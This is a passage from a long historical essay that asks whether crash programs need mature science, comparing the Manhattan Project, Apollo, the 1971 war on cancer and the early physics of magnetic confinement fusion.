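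The other surprise came in the spring and summer of 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium fissioned spontaneously five times as often as expected. In a gun design, which fires one piece of material into another, stray neutrons from those fissions could set off the plutonium too early and waste most of it. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and reorganized around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives.

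Both surprises were gaps in the underlying science, not manufacturing failures, because they came from facts of nature that helped determine whether a design would work. The gaps were limited, since physicists already knew that fission products can absorb neutrons and that heavy atoms can split spontaneously. They did not know how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons or how often plutonium-240 splits spontaneously, but they could measure both once they had large reactors and the plutonium those reactors made.

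### Parallel routes as insurance

The project could withstand these setbacks because Groves and Oppenheimer had deliberately pursued both uranium and plutonium. The gun-type uranium bomb relied on better-established physics but needed enriched uranium, which was very hard to produce. Plutonium was easier to separate because it differs chemically from uranium, but scientists knew much less about it. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had its one uranium bomb.

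Expert opinion about how to make the material was a poor guide. Frisch and Peierls favored thermal diffusion, which concentrates the lighter isotope near a heated surface, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the MAUD Committee rejected thermal diffusion, the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and plutonium, and backed gaseous diffusion. The Academy's committee preferred gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge but said another method might prove better. Both bombs depended on methods that the MAUD Committee had rejected in 1941. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, using some material that other plants had partly enriched, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

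The laboratory also guarded against errors in its measurements. Oppenheimer warned Groves that even careful experiments might contain unexpected errors, and several groups measured the number of neutrons per fission by different methods. Without these multiple measurements, the project might have kept Fermi's mistaken value for longer.

Pursuing parallel routes could not protect the project from a failure common to all of them, such as a fast chain reaction proving impossible. Nobody had demonstrated a fast chain reaction, but the physicists' theory and evidence were strongest on this point. Most of the serious unknowns, such as the diffusion barrier and plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission, threatened one route but left another open. The timing of neutron emission was an exception. A long enough delay after fission would have ruined both the uranium and the plutonium bomb, and Los Alamos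 did not have Wilson's reassuring result until July 1944.

### How settled the science was

The records partly support the usual account. By December 1942 physicists understood why a bomb should work, had a theory for calculating its size, and had a running reactor. Several quantities that determined the bomb's design and cost were still uncertain or unmeasured. Under the definition of mature science used earlier, the uranium gun was a borderline case, since physicists could predict that it would work, but their estimate of how much material it needed could have been off by a factor of several. The plutonium bomb did not meet the definition, because the design physicists expected to use would not have worked.

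The plutonium bomb therefore seems to be a success that began with immature science, which would refute the claim that a crash program needs mature science to succeed. One could fairly defend the claim by pointing out that plutonium was one branch of a larger program whose basic principle was sound from the start. But this defense weakens the claim, because a crash program would then need settled science only for what all its routes have in common, and could fund research to find out the rest.

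The Manhattan Project is a single success, so it cannot show how often similar programs succeed, or separate the effect of good physics from that of fear, nearly unlimited funds, talented staff or luck. German physicists also knew about fission, but Werner Heisenberg apparently made no bomb calculation until August 1945, according to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025).

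The order of events is a further difficulty, because some of the knowledge available in December 1942 came from the bomb effort itself. The American government increased its spending in stages as the physics improved, and during 1942 it was already coordinating measurements at nine institutions. If Roosevelt had committed the same money in the spring of 1940, it might have paid for the missing measurements two years sooner, or for factories designed around a bomb containing about a kilogram of uranium.

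## What was still unknown when Apollo began in 1961

Apollo is a clearer example than the atomic bomb of a crash program that began with settled science, because the laws of motion it relied on were almost three centuries old. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, *Chariots for Apollo*, 1979). The only American who had been to space by then was Alan Shepard, whose 15-minute flight on 5 May did not reach orbit. Engineers could calculate a path to the Moon, but nobody had docked two spacecraft, re-entered the atmosphere at the speed of a returning lunar capsule, or spent even two hours in space.

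### What the physics could predict

A rocket has to accelerate its unburned fuel as well as its cargo, so the fuel it needs grows quickly with the speed it must reach. The Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rule in 1903:

starting mass / final mass = e^(*v*/*c*)

Here *v* is the total change in speed, *c* is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.718. Planners could use Newton's laws to calculate *v* for each stage of a trip to the Moon, so they could compare designs before anyone built them.

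In direct ascent, one large spacecraft would land on the Moon and fly home. In lunar orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. The following comparison uses round numbers and leaves out the weight of engines, tanks and landing legs. The capsule that returns to Earth weighs 5.5 tonnes, the lander's cabin weighs 2 tonnes, and the exhaust speed is 3.1 kilometers per second. Entering lunar orbit takes a speed change of 0.9 kilometers per second, landing takes 2.0, climbing back to orbit takes 1.9, and leaving for Earth takes 1.0.

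With direct ascent, the capsule goes through all four changes, which add up to 5.8. The mass that a rocket must send toward the Moon is

5.5 × e^(5.8/3.1) ≈ 36 tonnes

With lunar orbit rendezvous, only the lander goes down and up, and only the capsule goes home:

- lander in lunar orbit: 2 × e^(3.9/3.1) ≈ 7.0 tonnes
- capsule in lunar orbit, with fuel to go home: 5.5 × e^(1.0/3.1) ≈ 7.6 tonnes
- both together, before entering lunar orbit: 14.6 × e^(0.9/3.1) ≈ 20 tonnes

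Rendezvous saves about 16 tonnes because the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home stay in lunar orbit. The Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch, and Apollo 11 sent about 44 tonnes toward the Moon. At that ratio, saving 16 tonnes cuts the launch mass by roughly 1,000 tonnes.

John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, was the main advocate of lunar orbit rendezvous. His October 1961 report, quoted by Alessi in *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*, claimed a "marked reduction in escape weight", meaning the mass sent toward the Moon. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he and his colleagues had oversold the saving, which made it harder to win people over. The equation was exact, but the result depended on how light a lander engineers could build. Even so, in the simple example above, rendezvous loses its advantage only if the lander's cabin weighs about 5.4 tonnes, almost as much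 as the capsule. The physicists who estimated the bomb's critical mass also had a good formula and uncertain inputs, but uncertainty about the lander's weight was much less likely to change the decision.

### The choice of a route

At least three routes to the Moon were physically possible. Besides the two already described, NASA considered assembling a large spacecraft in Earth orbit and sending it to the Moon from there. When Kennedy announced the goal, the US Air Force offered to land three men on the Moon by 1967, using direct flight, for $7.5 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Contending Modes*.

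Direct ascent needed a giant rocket called Nova. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, by the start of 1962 the rocket designer Wernher von Braun and others had made it clear that building Nova within the decade was unrealistic, while rendezvous in either Earth orbit or lunar orbit looked feasible. The objection to a rendezvous in lunar orbit was that astronauts who missed it would die there, days from Earth.

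NASA announced its choice of lunar orbit rendezvous on 11 July 1962, almost fourteen months after Kennedy's speech. According to a chronology on the website Apollo Explorer, NASA chose it because it expected a higher chance of success with about equal safety, a landing some months earlier, costs 10 to 15 percent lower, and the least new technical development. It also kept studying a two-man capsule for direct ascent as a backup. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had been uneasy about lunar orbit rendezvous well before the decision, and the committee's staff kept questioning it afterwards.

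NASA was therefore replacing a rocket it probably could not build in time with a maneuver that nobody had ever performed. Engineers could use the rocket equation to calculate how much mass the maneuver would save, but not to determine whether astronauts could learn to do it.

### Missing laws, measurements and know-how

"Unknown" can mean three things. A *missing law* is a general relationship that nobody has found, or a theory too weak to predict what a design will do. A *missing measurement* is a fact that people know how to obtain but haven't yet, such as plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission in 1942. *Missing know-how* is the inability to build or do something even though the relevant laws and facts are known. The first two are gaps in the underlying science, while the third is mostly a matter of how mature the tools are and how much practice people have had.

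| Open question in 1961 | Main gap | What largely settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the Moon's surface support a lander? | Measurement | Luna 9, February 1966; Surveyor 1, June 1966 |
| Could a capsule survive re-entry at 11 km/s? | Measurement | Project FIRE, April 1964 and May 1965; Apollo 4, November 1967 |
| Could people function after two weeks of weightlessness? | Measurement | Gemini 7, December 1965 |
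| How much radiation would a crew receive? | Measurement | Satellites and probes from 1958; Apollo 8, December 1968 |
| Could two spacecraft meet and dock? | Know-how | Gemini 6A, December 1965; Gemini 8, March 1966 |
| Could a small computer guide the spacecraft? | Know-how | Uncrewed Apollo flight, August 1966; Apollo 8, December 1968 |
| Would the F-1 engine burn steadily? | Know-how, and a theory able to predict stability | About 2,000 full-scale tests, October 1962 to September 1966 |

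### The lunar surface

In the 1950s the cosmologist Thomas Gold proposed that the Moon's smooth dark plains were low places full of fine dust worn from the highlands. The dust might be more than a mile deep in places, according to an article in *Time*'s Science section. If it was both deep and loose, a lander might sink into it.

Finding out whether the Moon's surface could support a spacecraft took no new physics, but it did require landing a machine there. American Ranger probes took close-up photographs in 1964 and 1965 before crashing into the surface. *The Lunar Surface* reports that scientists at a 1965 symposium concluded that people could land safely even on fine powder. The Soviet probe Luna 9 then landed without sinking, and four months later so did Surveyor 1, a heavier American craft that came down on three footpads.

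NASA could not wait for these landings before designing its own lander, and in November 1962 it chose a company to build it. Engineers had to work with guesses about the soil. In GeoPrac's *The Ultimate Geotechnical Engineering Challenge* (2007), one of them describes crushing basalt into a silty sand to use as artificial lunar soil. His team needed estimates of the soil's strength and density to calculate whether the footpads would hold and how far they would settle.

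Gold was right that a layer of fine powder covers the plains, but wrong about the danger to a lander, because the powder packs firmly a short way down. If Surveyor had sunk, NASA might have managed by using wider footpads or choosing a different landing site, but it would have had only three and a half years left.

### Heat, weightlessness and radiation

A capsule returning from the Moon meets the atmosphere at about 11 kilometers per second, compared with 7.8 for one returning from low Earth orbit. Energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram carries about twice as much energy. At the higher speed, the air in front of the capsule becomes hot enough to heat it strongly by radiation, and theoretical estimates of this effect disagreed. In Project FIRE, NASA sent two instrumented capsules into the atmosphere at more than 11 kilometers per second. The uncrewed Apollo 4 flight tested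 the real heat shield at about the same speed.

Doctors worried that long weightlessness might weaken the heart and circulation, or leave astronauts too disoriented to work. They had no theory that could rule this out. The Gemini program, which flew two-man crews in Earth orbit, lengthened its flights in steps, from four days in June 1965 to eight in August and almost fourteen in December. Frank Borman and James Lovell returned tired but healthy from the December flight, Gemini 7, which was longer than any Apollo mission.

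Apollo astronauts faced radiation from two main sources. Earth's radiation belts, which physicists discovered in 1958, were dangerous mainly to a crew that stayed in them, and Apollo crossed them in a few hours. Storms of particles from the Sun were harder to plan for because nobody could predict them reliably. NASA watched the Sun during missions, and the crew of Apollo 8, the first people to orbit the Moon, received a small dose. The low doses on Apollo flights reflect good measurements and some luck, because a severe solar storm struck in August 1972, between the last two lunar missions.

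### Rendezvous and the guidance computer

Rendezvous is the clearest example of how people can know the physical laws but lack the know-how to apply them. In June 1965, the astronaut James McDivitt tried to fly Gemini 4 toward the spent upper stage of its rocket by pointing at it and firing his thrusters, but he drifted farther away. Speeding up lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, where it takes longer to go around, so a pilot trying to catch something ahead may first have to slow down. Newton's laws imply this, but crews still had to learn to fly by it. Six months later, Gemini 6A came within about 30 centimeters of Gemini 7.

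Gemini 8 made the first docking in March 1966, more than three years after NASA had committed itself to lunar orbit rendezvous. Soon after the docking, a stuck thruster set the spacecraft spinning about once a second, and Neil Armstrong had to use the thrusters meant for re-entry to stop it.

The technology for Apollo's onboard computer was still immature in 1961. Most computers then filled cabinets or rooms, but Apollo needed one that could run for days in a small spacecraft without failing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on it in August 1961, and NASA agreed the next year to build it from integrated circuits, which were new and barely tested. Writing the programs also took much longer than expected. But engineers could test the computer on the ground and in flights without a crew, and radio tracking from Earth provided a second way to navigate.

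### Combustion instability in the F-1 engine

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines, each with 1.5 million pounds of thrust. Kerosene and liquid oxygen entered the combustion chamber through the injector, a round plate about a meter wide with thousands of small holes. A slight rise in pressure in one part of the chamber could make the fuel there burn faster, which raised the pressure further. In a fraction of a second, this feedback could produce a pressure wave that spun around the chamber about 500 times a second and damaged or destroyed the engine.

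Before Kennedy's speech, engineers already knew that combustion in the F-1 engine could become unstable. They fired full-size injectors 44 times between January 1959 and May 1960, and combustion became violently unstable in 20 of the tests, according to Oefelein and Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993). In a later test of a complete engine, a disturbance blew off both fuel lines and the engine burned up. Ten more episodes of instability followed, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, and NASA had no other engine that could do the job. NASA formed an emergency committee in July 1962, and in October the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, began an all-out effort called Project First.

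#### Competing theories

The first volume of Rocketdyne's *History* of the project covers the last three months of 1962. The combustion committee listed 18 possible sources of instability, including the stiffness of the nozzle and gas pockets in the pipes. Outside experts disagreed about the basic mechanism. Two visitors from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory thought the instability was a moving detonation to which the theory of sound waves did not apply. A Berkeley professor compared it to knock in a diesel engine, and a specialist from a NASA laboratory told the committee that all rocket engines were essentially unstable.

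In November the committee drew up six requirements for a stable injector, such as having no leaks and isolating the fuel supply from the combustion. It called them "platitudes" because neither tests nor theory yet supported them adequately. One research group at Rocketdyne thought an engine would be more stable if the fuel burned closer to the injector, but tests in 1963 suggested the opposite.

#### Bombs in a running engine

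Waiting for instability to occur by chance was an inefficient way to study it, so engineers set off a small bomb inside the chamber while the engine was running and measured how long the flame took to settle. The standard bomb held 13.5 grains of explosive powder, less than a gram, but it briefly raised the chamber pressure to about twice its normal level.

None of the three injectors that Project First started with ever recovered. Metal fins called baffles, which divided the injector's face into 13 compartments, made the waves less destructive but did not stop them. Engineers then changed the holes a few at a time. The measurements below, from Oefelein and Yang, involve several test injectors, so the rows do not form a single series.

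| Change to an injector with baffles | Recovery time before | Recovery time after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fuel holes, giving slower jets and bigger droplets | No recovery | About 420 milliseconds on average, very erratic |
| Fuel jets that meet farther from the plate than the oxygen jets do | 183 milliseconds on average | 27 milliseconds on average |
| Oxygen jets next to the baffles tilted away from them | About 60 milliseconds | Under 13 milliseconds |

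The first two changes moved the burning away from the sensitive region next to the injector. Engineers had reason to try this, because experiments at Princeton University had already suggested that instability depended on where the fuel burned. But they could not use theory to predict which combination of holes and angles would work. Some changes also had unacceptable drawbacks. Leaving a wide gap between the outer holes and the chamber wall cut the recovery time from 165 milliseconds to 7, but engineers rejected it because it reduced performance too much.

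By November 1965 the engine had passed its stability demonstrations, which required it to recover within 45 milliseconds. It received full approval for crewed flights in September 1966. Rocketdyne and NASA had run about 3,200 full-scale tests during the engine's development, about 2,000 of them in Project First. They had tried 14 basic patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles.

Later, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any combustion instability, according to NASA. That record alone would be weak evidence that the engine was safe. If each engine had a 4.5 percent chance of failing, all 65 would still succeed about one time in twenty, yet a rocket with five of them would fail on about one launch in five. The bomb tests are better evidence because engineers repeatedly and deliberately created the dangerous disturbance and watched the engine recover.

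Engineers never fully explained the instabilities, and they only partly understood a weaker 500-cycle "buzz" that persisted. In 1993, more than twenty years after the Moon landing, Oefelein and Yang wrote that predicting such instabilities was still a significant challenge and that full-scale test data remained designers' most reliable guide.

### Whether any of these was a scientific problem

Solving a scientific problem, as defined earlier, depends on a discovery that nobody can yet schedule. Most of Apollo's open questions do not fit that definition. NASA could decide years ahead when to land a probe or keep two men in orbit for two weeks, but it could not ensure a favorable result. If Borman and Lovell had come back seriously ill, doctors would have had to find out why and what to do about it, and that could have been a scientific problem with no obvious end date. Apollo was fortunate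 that its missing measurements mostly turned out well.

The F-1 comes closest to the definition. In late 1962 engineers could list experiments to run, but not the steps that would lead to a stable engine, and they did not know which of their theories to believe. The basic laws of fluids and chemistry were known, but they were of little use for prediction because nobody could solve them for burning fuel inside a real chamber. Engineers were therefore missing more than know-how, even though baffles had already helped to steady smaller engines. Under the earlier definition of mature science, engineers must be able to predict whether a design will work before they build it. The physics of Apollo's main engine did not meet that standard, although the physics of its trajectory did.

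Experience still gave managers some idea of the schedule. Leonard Bostwick, an engine manager at NASA, thought the type and timing of problems in a new rocket engine were predictable, though their exact nature was not. According to Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), he concluded that engine programs needed five to seven years. Bostwick was probably generalizing from engines that eventually worked, which would make the pattern look more reliable than it was. But if he was right, a program can sometimes set a date for solving a problem nobody yet understands, provided people have solved several similar ones.

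Apollo is therefore poor evidence that every essential part of a crash program needs mature science. It better supports the weaker claim that a program can tolerate gaps in theory where it has a quick and reliable test. Project First averaged about ten full-scale tests a week for four years, and engineers could tell almost at once from each bomb whether a design was better than the last. If each test had taken a year to produce a result, the same money could have paid for thousands of tests at once, but engineers could have used the results to improve their designs only a few times before 1970.

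## The war on cancer from 1971

In a health message to Congress in February 1971, President Nixon said that the challenge of reaching the Moon "was technological; it did not require new theoretical breakthroughs" (quoted in *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig's 1977 history of the National Cancer Act). He said that most medical research, including cancer research, still needed breakthroughs, and that money often could not force them. He asked for an extra $100 million for cancer anyway, because he thought the field might have reached the point where results come quickly. He signed the Act on 23 December 1971.

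### The dispute before the Act

The campaign for the Act began with a comparison to Apollo. On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page newspaper advertisement, *Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer* (1969). The philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies had set up the committee that year. The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy: "We lack only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the Moon. It proposed trying to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution with the same deadline, and Rettig notes that no scientist or official publicly called it preposterous.

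The two best-known warnings came from the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and from James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying "to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity." Watson predicted "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity." Cook's *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* takes both quotations from *The Emperor of All Maladies*, Siddhartha Mukherjee's 2010 history of cancer. Neither man appears in the index of Rettig's much earlier book.

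Speeches and testimony from 1971 are better evidence of what experts thought beforehand, and Rettig reports several in which experts made the same point. John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told a Senate subcommittee in March that researchers lacked the kind of understanding behind the Manhattan Project and the space program. Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, warned that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. When Senator Claiborne Pell asked whether doctors would have conquered cancer if the government had spent as much on it as on reaching the Moon, Robert Marston, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), answered "absolutely no" because "we would have chosen the wrong places to put the money 10 years ago."

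These witnesses had interests of their own. Their main objection was that the Senate bill would take the National Cancer Institute out of the NIH, which paid for much of the research at medical schools. Cooper's association supported a campaign on the scale the bill's backers wanted. Time's *The Politics of Cancer* describes a compromise that kept cancer research inside the NIH but sent its budget requests straight to the White House, and the final Act did much the same. Few of the experts who thought the science immature thought the government should wait. They wanted the money to support basic research too.

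### What nobody knew in 1971

A cancer is a population of cells that multiply and spread when they should not. In 1971 biologists knew that radiation, some chemicals and some animal viruses could cause cancer, but they did not know which genes made cells cancerous, or whether those genes were the cells' own or came from a virus.

They also lacked the tools to find out, since practical methods of reading DNA date from 1977. A researcher interviewed by Annenberg Learner estimated that a cancer cell might differ from a normal one in only five to eight genes out of nearly 30,000. (Biologists now count about 20,000.)

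### The bet on tumor viruses

The most tightly planned part of the effort was the Special Virus Cancer Program, which the National Cancer Institute had started in 1964 to search for viruses that cause leukemia. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus causes tumors in chickens, and others had since found tumor viruses in mice and cats. Vaccines had recently brought polio under control, and if a virus caused human cancer, a vaccine might prevent that disease too, even before anyone understood how a cell becomes cancerous.

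Managers planned the research in stages and bought much of it by contract, rather than waiting for scientists to propose projects. A news article in *Science*, *Special Virus Cancer Program*, called the program a "biological moonshot" and asked whether anyone could target basic research this way.

The program produced no human cancer vaccine. It concentrated on retroviruses, the family behind many animal tumors, but most human cancers turned out to have no viral cause. Spiegelman reported in 1972 that human breast tumors contained genetic material resembling that of a mouse tumor virus, but nobody has established that such a virus causes breast cancer in women. In 1974 a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticized the program for letting a small circle of scientists control the contracts, and for choosing such a narrow target when so little was known.

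The general idea that viruses cause cancer had some merit. They cause somewhat fewer than one in ten cancers worldwide, and vaccines now protect against two of the most important viruses, hepatitis B (from 1981), which can cause liver cancer, and human papillomavirus (from 2006), which causes cervical cancer. But neither is a retrovirus, so extra contracts in the 1970s would have helped little if the new teams had also assumed that retroviruses were the main cause.

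### How a chicken virus led to human cancer genes

Retrovirus research did help explain cancer, though not in the way the program's planners expected. Rous's chicken virus has a gene, now called *src*, that makes infected cells cancerous. The virus can multiply without *src*, so biologists wondered where the gene had come from. Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop in San Francisco, working with Peter Vogt, answered the question in three steps.

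1. They made a radioactive DNA copy of the virus's genes, using an enzyme called reverse transcriptase.
2. They mixed the copy with genetic material from a mutant virus that lacked *src*. Every part of the copy except *src* found a match and stuck to it. They removed the matched parts, which left a probe that would stick only to *src*.
3. They mixed the probe with DNA from healthy birds. It stuck to DNA from chickens and, less tightly, to DNA from more distant relatives such as ducks and emus.

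They published the result in March 1976. A gene shared by such distantly related birds was unlikely to have come from a recent infection. It was a normal part of the cell, and an ancestor of the virus had picked it up. Cancer could therefore start when something damaged a cell's own genes, with no virus involved. By the early 1980s other groups had found damaged genes of this kind, called oncogenes, in human tumors.

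In a review that Memorial Sloan Kettering published for the Act's fiftieth anniversary in 2021, Craig Thompson, then president of the New York cancer center, presents this discovery as a return on the Act's investment. That is partly fair, because the virus program supplied laboratories in the field with money, viruses and enzymes. But some of the missing science was already under way when Nixon signed the Act. The experiment also depended on reverse transcriptase, which Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered in 1970, and on mutant viruses that researchers had isolated by 1971.

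### From a chromosome to a drug

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, shows how long it can take to turn such knowledge into a treatment. The drug treats chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Peter Nowell and David Hungerford find an unusually small chromosome, later called the Philadelphia chromosome, in patients' leukemia cells |
| 1973 | Janet Rowley shows that chromosomes 9 and 22 have exchanged pieces |
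| 1982–1985 | Several groups find that the exchange joins two genes, *BCR* and *ABL* |
| 1990 | Researchers put the joined gene into the blood-forming cells of mice, and the mice develop a similar leukemia |
| 1996 | Brian Druker, Nicholas Lydon and colleagues report that a compound kills cells with the joined gene and largely spares normal ones |
| 1998 | The first patients take the drug |
| May 2001 | The US Food and Drug Administration approves it |

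The joined gene, *BCR-ABL*, produces an enzyme that is always switched on and keeps the cell dividing. Imatinib blocks the enzyme. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took an adequate dose after an older treatment had failed. Virus research also helped here, because biologists first identified *ABL* in a virus that causes leukemia in mice.

Much of this work had to be done in order. Chemists could not aim a drug at the enzyme until somebody had found it, and geneticists could not isolate the joined gene until they had methods for copying pieces of DNA. More money might have shortened some of the gaps, but the whole sequence began 11 years before the Act and took 41 years, of which testing in people and approval took only three.

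Chronic myeloid leukemia was also an unusually easy target, because a single fusion gene drives nearly every case. The disease accounts for less than 1 percent of new American cancer cases. Most of the common tumors have several genetic faults, which differ from patient to patient. The biologist Robert Weinberg, quoted in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *War on Cancer Needs to Refocus to Stay Ahead of Disease*, recalls that the discovery of oncogenes gave researchers "the illusion" that they would soon understand cancer as simply as the laws of physics. Finding one important mechanism did not make the whole field of cancer research mature.

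### Money and deaths

The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $233 million in 1971 to $762 million in 1976, more than doubling after inflation, and was about $7.2 billion in 2024. The 1976 budget was only about 0.04 percent of American GDP, a tenth of the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peak. That gap could support the argument that the program missed its deadline for lack of money, but Marston's answer to Pell suggests that a larger budget would have gone to the wrong places.

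The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for twenty years after the Act. It peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 percent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The 2023 rate was a little under 30 percent below the 1971 rate. The society's full report, *Cancer statistics, 2026*, estimates that the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. But it projects about 626,000 American cancer deaths in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 1969, when the population was smaller and younger.

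The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, compared with similar people without cancer, has also risen, from 49 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026). This measure can exaggerate progress. Suppose a man will die of a tumor at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he counts as dying within five years, but if screening finds it at 63, he counts as a survivor.

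Survival with cancer that has spread to distant organs is better evidence of improved treatment, because earlier detection affects it less. *Cancer statistics, 2026* reports that it rose from 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent. For lung cancer that has spread this far, survival rose from 2 to 10 percent.

The American Cancer Society attributes the fall in deaths to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and her colleagues estimated this in 2024 for five cancers, using statistical models of deaths averted between 1975 and 2020.

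| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment 75%, screening 25% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | Screening 79%, treatment 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | Screening 100% |

Less smoking therefore accounts for about 57 percent of the total, screening for 23 percent and treatment for 20 percent. These figures understate treatment somewhat, because they leave out leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, where most of the improvement came from better drugs. They also cover only the first years of modern immunotherapy, which uses the patient's immune system against the tumor. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* finds that lung cancer deaths among American men fell by 2.3 percent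 a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2024. New drugs probably explain part of the faster decline.

The largest gain came from the decline in smoking and owes little to the search for cancer genes. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the US Surgeon General declared it a cause in 1964. That science was settled before the 1971 Act, but reducing smoking still took decades of taxes, warnings and restrictions.

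### Many diseases

A further objection is that cancer was never a single goal. David said in February 1971 that it was "probably many" diseases and that a single cure was unlikely. Even the 1969 advertisement counted about 200 types, and claimed that drugs could cure four of them. Apollo would succeed if it landed people on the Moon, but nobody had defined how many cancers doctors would have to cure, or in what share of patients, for the war on cancer to succeed.

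The war on cancer had some early successes against individual cancers before scientists understood their genetics. In 1965 Barnett Rosenberg, while studying how electric fields affect bacteria, noticed that platinum from his electrodes stopped the bacteria dividing. The National Cancer Institute helped test platinum compounds as cancer drugs. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn began combining one of them, cisplatin, with two older drugs to treat testicular cancer that had spread. Doctors had previously cured perhaps one such patient in ten, but the new combination cured most of them. Nobody knew which genes drove the disease, but doctors could see within weeks whether a tumor was shrinking, so trial and error worked for them much as it had for the engineers of the F-1.

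### A failed program or a late success

The war on cancer failed as a crash program because it missed its deadline. A more favorable reading is that it funded the science it lacked and produced results later. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who led the Senate panel behind the Act, held this view. According to the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer Subject Guide* (2023), he then chaired the panel that reviewed the program for the president. Memorial Sloan Kettering quotes him as saying in 1995 that basic research was clearly necessary "before we could hope to cure" such diseases. He was looking back more than twenty years and defending his own program, and he had also been chairman of the center's hospital.

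In the same review, Thompson says that modern treatments needed tools of cell and molecular biology that the Act paid for. But some of the most important tools came from Cambridge, England, where scientists developed a leading method of reading DNA and the technique for mass-producing identical antibodies, on which many cancer drugs depend.

It is also unclear how much of the American money was new to basic science. Spiegelman complained in the newsletter The Cancer Letter that funds for basic biology had shrunk as cancer funds grew, and that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert." Schmidt replied that the cancer program had increased spending on basic research, at least within the National Cancer Institute. They could both have been right. If so, the program paid for some of the basic science it lacked with money that might otherwise have funded similar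 work under a different program.

It is still plausible that the surge in cancer funding in the 1970s was worthwhile. Cancer funding supported much of the research on oncogenes, and imatinib could not have been developed without work of that kind. But almost any field that receives billions of dollars for fifty years will produce something useful, so late successes alone cannot show that the surge was worthwhile. Whether it was depends on how much later the same discoveries would have come if the budget had grown slowly, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

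## Magnetic confinement fusion since 1951

Fusion power is the other standard example of a program that started before its science was ready, but many fusion researchers blame its slow progress on a lack of money. The record allows a partial test of the two explanations because American planners wrote down in 1976 what each level of funding should achieve, and the government then spent far less than their faster plans required.

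### What a power plant needs

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they form helium and release a neutron, which carries 80 percent of the energy. The nuclei repel each other, so a power plant has to heat them to at least about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms.

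A magnetic field can hold a plasma away from solid walls because charged particles spiral tightly around the field lines and do not easily cross them. In a straight tube they would escape through the ends, so most designs bend the tube into a doughnut. Bending weakens the field on the outer side, which makes particles drift toward the wall unless the field lines also twist around the doughnut. A tokamak produces much of this twist by driving an electric current through the plasma, while a stellarator uses mainly specially shaped external coils.

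In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement would have to be. Let *n* be the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic meter and *T* their temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees). The confinement time, *τ*, is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. Each cubic meter then loses 3*nT*/*τ* of heat per second. Fusion reactions occur *n*²*R*/4 times per second, where *R* is a reaction rate that physicists can measure, and the helium from each reaction leaves 3,500 keV in the plasma. A plasma keeps itself hot when the two are equal, which gives

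*n* × *T* × *τ* = 12*T*² / (3,500 × *R*)

At 15 keV, *R* is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic meters per second, so the "triple product" on the left must reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Radiation losses raise the target somewhat. The congressional auditors' report *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (GAO, 1983) gives the same target in plainer terms, as 300 trillion particles per cubic centimeter held for one second at 100 million degrees Celsius.

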